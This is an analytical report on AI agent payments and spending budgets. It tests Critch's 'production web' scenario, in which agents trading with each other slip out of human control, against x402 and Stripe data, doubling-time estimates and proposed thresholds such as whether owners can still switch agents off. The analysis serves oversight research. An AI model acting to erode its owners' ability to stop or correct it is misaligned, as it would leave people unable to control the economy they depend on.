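With a standing budget, a person sets the total an agent can spend but doesn't approve each purchase. For example, a research firm might give an agent $400 for a month, with at most $2 per purchase and 12 approved sellers. The agent makes 8,000 purchases at four cents each and spends $320. Approving them one by one, at ten seconds each, would take about 22 hours, and that labor would cost more than the data. With the budget, a manager gives approval once, and the firm can lose at most $400.

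A spending limit set in advance can give an agent's owner real control. The owner knows the worst possible loss, and ordinary code can enforce the limit even if someone tricks the language model. Robinhood, for instance, keeps the money for its customers' trading agents in a separate account, with hard spending limits and a button that shuts the agent off. Company directors likewise keep control of a company without approving every small purchase. A manager who thinks carefully about one budget may also exercise more control than one who approves 8,000 purchases without reading them.

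However, a spending cap doesn't control what the agent's spending achieves. The manager decides whether to renew the budget partly from the agent's own account of its results, and may never hear of the sellers it ignored. Caps also tend to rise as people come to trust the software, as Lio's customers have raised theirs for purchasing agents. Some caps rise automatically. If a company lets its agent spend up to 80% of last month's sales, the budget doubles when sales double, without further approval.

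Individual spending caps also don't control the market as a whole. Each of 10,000 companies could set a sensible budget, and together they could still produce an economy that none of them chose. Critch's scenario could happen with every agent staying within its budget, as long as owners kept renewing those budgets because their competitors did.

Both arguments are partly right. An enforced cap limits the owner's losses, but it gives the owner control over what the agent does only if the owner could let the budget run out. A household can cancel its shopping agent's budget and go to a shop, and the research firm can buy its data by subscription. The owner of a factory that has dismissed its buyers and reaches all its suppliers through agents could also cancel the budget, but that would stop production, which the owner might not be able to afford.

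## What scale and growth would confirm or refute the story

If a factory owner could no longer afford to switch off the purchasing agents, that would be strong evidence for Critch's story, but it would arrive late. Earlier evidence is easier to misread, because a rise in agent payments could be an early step toward a machine-run economy or just growth within a niche. An observation helps us decide between these readings only if it fits one much better than the other.

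### How much an observation counts

Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of the observation if a production web is forming ÷ chance of the observation if agent commerce stays a niche

A ratio well above 1 supports the production web, a ratio well below 1 supports the niche reading, and a ratio near 1 should hardly change anyone's mind. Readers can update their opinion by multiplying the odds they give the production web by the ratio. Someone who gives it a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9. If they then see evidence that is three times as likely under the production web as under the niche reading, their odds become 3 to 9, which is a 25% chance.

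*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* gives no dates for the slow versions of its production web story. Little trade between agents in 2026 is therefore almost as likely if a production web will form later as if one never will. If those probabilities are, say, 90% and 98%, seeing little trade lowers a 10% belief in the production web only to 9.3%.

Now suppose someone had been 95% sure that, if a web were forming, agents would be paying each other a billion dollars a month by the end of 2026. Low volume then had only a 5% chance, so the ratio is 0.05, and seeing low volume lowers the same 10% belief to about 0.6%.

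So a quiet year nearly rules out the dated prediction but is only weak evidence against the undated one. This makes the slow story hard to refute, which is a weakness, because a story that fits any year's figures predicts very little. Its believers can fix this by committing to a period. If they spread their expectations evenly over 20 years, ten quiet years would cut the ratio to about one half. Critch and Tsimerman's scenario does give dates, such as humanoid robots becoming common from 2027, so anyone who adopted it as a forecast could soon be shown wrong.

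High volume can be just as uninformative. If agents placed a fifth of all online orders in 2030, people might simply have found an easier way to shop. High self-containment is also fairly likely under the niche reading, because wallet operators who pay themselves already produce it. Evidence that the members of a closed group have separate owners and deliver real goods would rule out most of those cases and raise the ratio.

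Several observations can be combined by multiplying their ratios, but only if the observations are independent. One operator's new software could cause more payments, more wallets and faster first payments, in which case all three should count as one observation.

### How many doublings away

Growth forecasts are easier to compare as doublings:

doublings needed = log2(target ÷ present)

time needed = doublings needed × doubling time

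Log2 gives the number of times a figure has to double to grow by a given multiple. For example, log2(8) is 3 because doubling three times multiplies a figure by eight.

SAP's *The state of e-commerce* (2026) projects world online retail sales of $6.88 trillion in 2026. One per cent of that is about $5.73 billion a month. Hodge's highest estimate for identifiable agents on x402 is $11,000 a month, which would have to grow about 521,000-fold, or double about 19 times, to reach that level.

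Delegated purchases start much closer to a large share of spending. Agents spent $20 million through Stripe's wallet over the Black Friday weekend, compared with about $40 billion in total Stripe payments a year earlier. Reaching a tenth of that total, or $4 billion, would require agent spending to grow 200-fold, which is 7.6 doublings.

The table shows how the wait changes with the starting figure and the doubling time:

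| Starting figure | Target | Doublings | Doubling every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $11,000 a month (Hodge, identifiable agents) | 1% of world online retail | 19.0 | 4.7 years | 9.5 years | 19 years |
| $120,000 a month (Hodge, permissive test) | 1% of world online retail | 15.5 | 3.9 years | 7.8 years | 15.5 years |
| $1.5 million a month (x402 after filtering) | 1% of world online retail | 11.9 | 3.0 years | 6.0 years | 11.9 years |
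| 0.05% of spending (Stripe) | A tenth | 7.6 | 1.9 years | 3.8 years | 7.6 years |
| One order in 6,150 (Manic) | A tenth | 9.3 | 2.3 years | 4.6 years | 9.3 years |

A starting figure that is wrong by a factor of ten changes the answer by 3.3 doublings. An error in the doubling time matters more because it multiplies the whole wait. The top three rows all describe x402 payments and differ mainly in how strict their definition of a buyer is, but the choice of row changes the answer by three and a half years even with a fairly short doubling time.

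The target also grows with online sales, which in the US were 9.8% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to SAP. If world sales grew at that rate and agents' spending doubled every year, the 19-year wait would become about 22 years. Growth also usually slows, because the people who are easiest to persuade adopt a product first. A share that has reached 10% of the market can double only three more times, to 80%.

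Reaching either target would not show who was selling. The formula estimates when agents might handle a given amount of money, but not whether they would pay any of it to other agents.

### Why x402 has no doubling time

CryptoSlate reports filtered monthly figures from Artemis. The value of x402 payments peaked at $5.15 million in November 2025 and fell to $1.19 million by May 2026. (The article's average payment of 52 cents implies $1.5 million for May, which is still a steep fall.) The number of payments peaked at 4.85 million in December, dropped to about 230,000 in February and recovered to 2.89 million in May.

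Measured from February, payments grew 12.5-fold in three months, doubling every 25 days. If that continued for another year, agents would make about 70 billion payments a month. But measured from December, payments fell by 41%, so neither trend is a sensible basis for a forecast.

The unfiltered figures on Base show much the same pattern. Ling and colleagues counted 64.3 million payments in November 2025 and 43.0 million in December, but about 4.4 million a month from January to June 2026. The number of paying wallets fell from October, reaching 14,581 in January. A rise in June came from one payer and one recipient. Hodge found that the number of likely agents rose in the spring, peaked mid-year and then fell.

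A doubling time describes steady growth, and none of these series grew steadily. The sharpest changes mostly reflect particular operators starting or stopping. A doubling time is worth calculating only if a series covers at least a year under one definition, rises in most months, and still rises without its largest payer and largest recipient.

### CoinMart and the subsidised payment count

The fast variant of Critch's story is much easier to test because it has a timetable. It begins with CoinMart promoting transactions in its own currency, GasCoin. Companies involved with x402 have similarly encouraged payments by offering transactions without network fees and publishing rankings.

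The comparison is weaker on who profits. GasCoin can rise in price, but USDC is meant to stay at one dollar however often it changes hands. A stablecoin issuer earns more when people hold more of its coins, but tiny payments require very little money. Apparently $10,000 was enough to start lnpay's 31.6 million payments.

A blockchain with its own token is closer to CoinMart. But *AI Agents Made 8 Million Payments on the XRP Ledger* (Daodu, 2026) reports that the price of XRP, the ledger's token, kept falling despite a month with 8 million x402 payments. One month is a short test, and many other things affect a token's price. Still, if payments don't raise the price, a promoter has less reason to keep subsidising them.

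In the story, CoinMart's software also finds the deals, and the DAOs built with it spend their earnings on computing power to bargain better. This reinvestment turns a promotion into an economy. In reality, x402 only carries payments, and most of the money lnpay took in went back to its source.

The timetables differ even more. Critch's DAOs grow from five on day 30 to dozens on day 60, so if "dozens" means 24 to 40, their number doubles every 10 to 13 days. Early in the second year, their factories are spreading across the Earth. Coinbase launched x402 in May 2025. If that was day one, early December 2026 is about day 570, and the fast variant has already failed. A supporter could start counting from a more capable bargaining program instead, but would have to say which one.

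### What forecasters expect

Eric Jardine of Chainalysis expects agent payments to grow exponentially because of network effects, according to Grigera Naón's article. If more sellers accept x402, a wallet becomes more useful to an agent, and more agents with wallets give other sellers a reason to join. This is plausible, and many payment systems have grown that way.

But network effects should also increase the number of separate buyers and sellers, and the number of buyers on Base fell sharply while payments were near their peak. According to Crowdfund Insider, Chainalysis's earlier analysis found that growth had "moderated into early 2026". Network effects can also reduce use, since sellers may drop a payment method that few customers use.

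Visa, in its research with Artemis, expects cards and stablecoins to merge into one system. Cards would suit purchases that an agent makes for a person, stablecoins would suit tiny payments between programs, and many tasks would use both. Visa paid for the research and would profit from this outcome, but MPP already settles payments by card or stablecoin, and several card protocols are adding stablecoins. The forecast barely affects the odds of a production web, because it concerns how agents pay and not whom they pay.

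Sceptical retail analysts expect agent commerce to stay small. Andrew Lipsman, a former eMarketer analyst, tested three headline claims in *An Agentic Commerce Reality Check*. *Agentic Commerce is a Collective Hallucination*, published in his newsletter Media, Ads & Commerce, draws on 20 years in online retail, in which a dozen supposed revolutions came and went. It argues that people should, by default, expect a product to fail if excitement about it comes before clear customer demand. It also describes a stalemate in which agents need shops to rebuild their websites and product data, but shops shouldn't spend that money until agents bring in a meaningful share of sales.

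The track record is a good reason to discount excited forecasts. The stalemate is a weaker argument than it was, because most of the agent orders Forter saw in late November went through shops' ordinary web pages. Online shopping supports both sides, since the newsletter calls it wildly overhyped, yet it now makes up 16.9% of US retail.

The sceptics' case is also mainly about shoppers. Activant Capital, an investment firm, argues that emotion limits what consumers will hand to an agent, while companies are limited only by how much judgement a purchase needs. It estimates that agents could soon handle a third to a half of what companies spend. Activant looks for companies to invest in, so it has a reason to be hopeful, and agents that could handle spending will not necessarily decide on it alone. But its distinction between consumers and companies is a good one, and a production web would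 have to begin with company purchasing.

Forecasts for consumer shopping imply very different speeds:

- Ndidi Oteh, who runs the consulting business Accenture Song, said agents made less than 1% of US purchases on Black Friday and Cyber Monday and could reach 10% next year, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption*. From 1%, that means doubling every 3.6 months. From Stripe's 0.05%, it means doubling every 48 days.
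- EMARKETER's *Retail's AI reckoning* (2026) expects "AI-driven commerce" in the US to grow from under $50 billion in 2026 to nearly $300 billion by 2030, which means doubling about every 19 months. Its starting share of 3% is 60 times Stripe's, so it probably includes many sales in which AI only advised the shopper.
- Forrester, a research firm, expects agents to become a trusted part of online shopping gradually, and gives no overnight date.

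*The 0.0001% Problem* (Vaughn, 2026) compares the $50 million that x402 had carried by April 2026 with forecasts of $300 billion to $1 trillion by 2030 from Bain, McKinsey and JP Morgan. That $50 million is 0.01% of the $500 billion midpoint, a hundred times the share in the title, and would have to double about 13 times to reach it. The comparison is too harsh, because McKinsey's forecast is for retail sales to consumers, and very few of those go through x402. Stripe's figures are a fairer starting point.

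Yang is one of the few forecasters to discuss a market in which agents buy from each other. The argument is that the price of reaching a given score on a test of language models has fallen by a median factor of about 50 a year, so jobs that were too small to be worth anyone's time could become worth buying. But cheaper models also make it cheaper for an agent to do the job itself, so the volume of work could grow without much trade. Yang rated 40 agent products at an average of 3.2 out of 5 for autonomy, and considers the size of an agent-only market extremely difficult to estimate.

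### Signs that would separate the two readings

Moon and Boudreaux note that no widely accepted measures exist for how far people have lost control of decisions. The thresholds below are this reference's own round numbers, proposed as starting points for debate, and better data should replace them.

The slow story has no dates, so the thresholds depend on the size of trade. They apply once agent-to-agent transactions between separately owned firms reach $10 billion a year, excluding purchases for resale. The story makes clear predictions about what trade should look like at that size. If trade never grows that large, the production web will not have begun on a scale that matters.

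| Sign | Would support a production web | Would count against it | Who could publish the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agent sellers | At least 10,000 whose software decides the terms, each with ten or more unrelated buyers | Fewer than 500 | Agent marketplaces, Coinbase, trackers such as ASPERN |
| Reciprocity between firms | Above 0.1, and at least twice the level among ordinary firms in the same industries | No higher than among ordinary firms | Tax agencies that collect electronic invoices |
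| Self-containment | Above 50%, after rising for three years among the same firms | Below 10% and not rising | National statistics offices |
| Physical inputs | At least 20% of the trade is in materials, machines and energy | Less than 1% | Manufacturers, and purchasing-software companies such as Pactum |
| Owners' ability to stop purchases | Most tested firms lose over half their output within a month of switching the agents off | Nine in ten keep at least 90% of their output | The firms, their auditors and insurers |
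| Profit gap | Firms without human sign-off earn at least 2 percentage points more, three years in a row | A gap of less than half a point | Economists with access to company accounts |

#### Independent agent sellers

The threshold requires unrelated buyers because many sellers can appear without any real trade, as happened in x402's catalogue. The closest thing to a running count is ASPERN's tracker, which lists 1,179 suppliers on Virtuals' job system, 413,569 jobs between agents on Base, and $1.0 million settled between agents in total. That averages less than $3 a job, if the two totals cover the same work. The tracker can't show that the parties are independent or that a model made the decisions, and Virtuals could help by publishing evidence on both. A small number of sellers would be the weakest of the negative signs, because a web of a few giant firms would also have few sellers.

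#### Reciprocity and self-containment

The reciprocity of 0.025 on Base is between addresses. The useful figure is reciprocity between firms, compared with the level in ordinary trade in the same industries. Steelmakers and machine makers already buy from each other, so agents that trade in those industries will show some reciprocity even if nothing unusual is happening.

The direction of change in self-containment matters as much as its level. A group whose self-containment starts at 15% and rises five points a year would take seven years to reach 50%, which would leave time to notice. Statistics offices already estimate how much each industry buys from every other one, but they would need to add a survey question on whether software made the purchase.

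#### Physical inputs

Agents that traded only data and computing power could meet several of the other thresholds without coming close to forming a web that could run alone. Trade in physical goods is also harder to fake, because someone has to deliver them, and it can't grow as fast as software. In the fast story, each factory builds five more a day, so the number of factories doubles about every nine hours. Real factories take months or years to build, so fast growth in payments is weak evidence of how quickly this sign could appear.

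#### Owners' ability to stop purchases

This sign bears most directly on control, because all the others could appear even in firms whose software faithfully served their owners. A company could test for it without shutting everything down by handing a random tenth of its suppliers back to human buyers for a month, then comparing late deliveries, prices and lost production with the rest. If the company no longer employs anyone who knows the suppliers, that is already some evidence that it would struggle to return to human buyers.

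Moon and Boudreaux point out that organisations can return decisions to humans only if they keep the people and knowledge to do so. They also suggest minimum levels of human participation in areas such as critical infrastructure. For example, a regulator could require an electricity company to pass a yearly test with its purchasing agents switched off.

A test at one firm could still mislead, because a company might manage a month without agents while its suppliers kept theirs running, but fail if they all stopped using agents at once. An industry would have to test several connected firms together to find out.

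#### Profit gaps

Critch's control loop works only if firms lose money by keeping human sign-off. Companies can now test that trade-off on AWS's marketplace for business software, where they can give an agent a budget and choose which purchases still need a person's approval (Shao 2026, *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*). Matt Yanchyshyn, who runs the marketplace, said speed was the most important thing at present and that buyers couldn't wait three months for the latest AI tools. This is the pressure Critch describes, but Yanchyshyn has a commercial interest in customers buying faster.

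A manager's sign-off may not be the main delay. Shao cites a survey by the review site G2 in which 39% of business software buyers named IT security reviews as the biggest hold-up after choosing a product. If an agent can finish a review in minutes, a firm could keep a manager's final approval and lose little time.

If a company spends half its sales revenue on purchases, dropping sign-off would have to make those purchases 4% cheaper, or raise sales through faster transactions, to reach the threshold of a two-point gap. A gap that large, year after year, would put serious pressure on competitors.

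It would be better to follow the same firms before and after they stopped requiring sign-off than to compare different firms at one moment. Well-run companies may adopt agents first and would earn more anyway, which would make that comparison misleading. Better still, a large company could set the approval limit at $10,000 in some randomly chosen branches and $50,000 in others. Yang uses data from Ramp to track AI spending at more than 70,000 US businesses, and Ramp might be able to help with a before-and-after study if its customers reported their approval rules.

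Researchers should also measure the profit gap separately for large and small orders. Bill Fitzgerald of Vanta, which sells compliance software, told Shao he expects agents to make more small purchases without a person, but said deals worth millions will always involve one. If he is right, the profit gap will exist for office software but be close to zero for steel mills, and the control loop will be weakest in the industries a production web depends on most.
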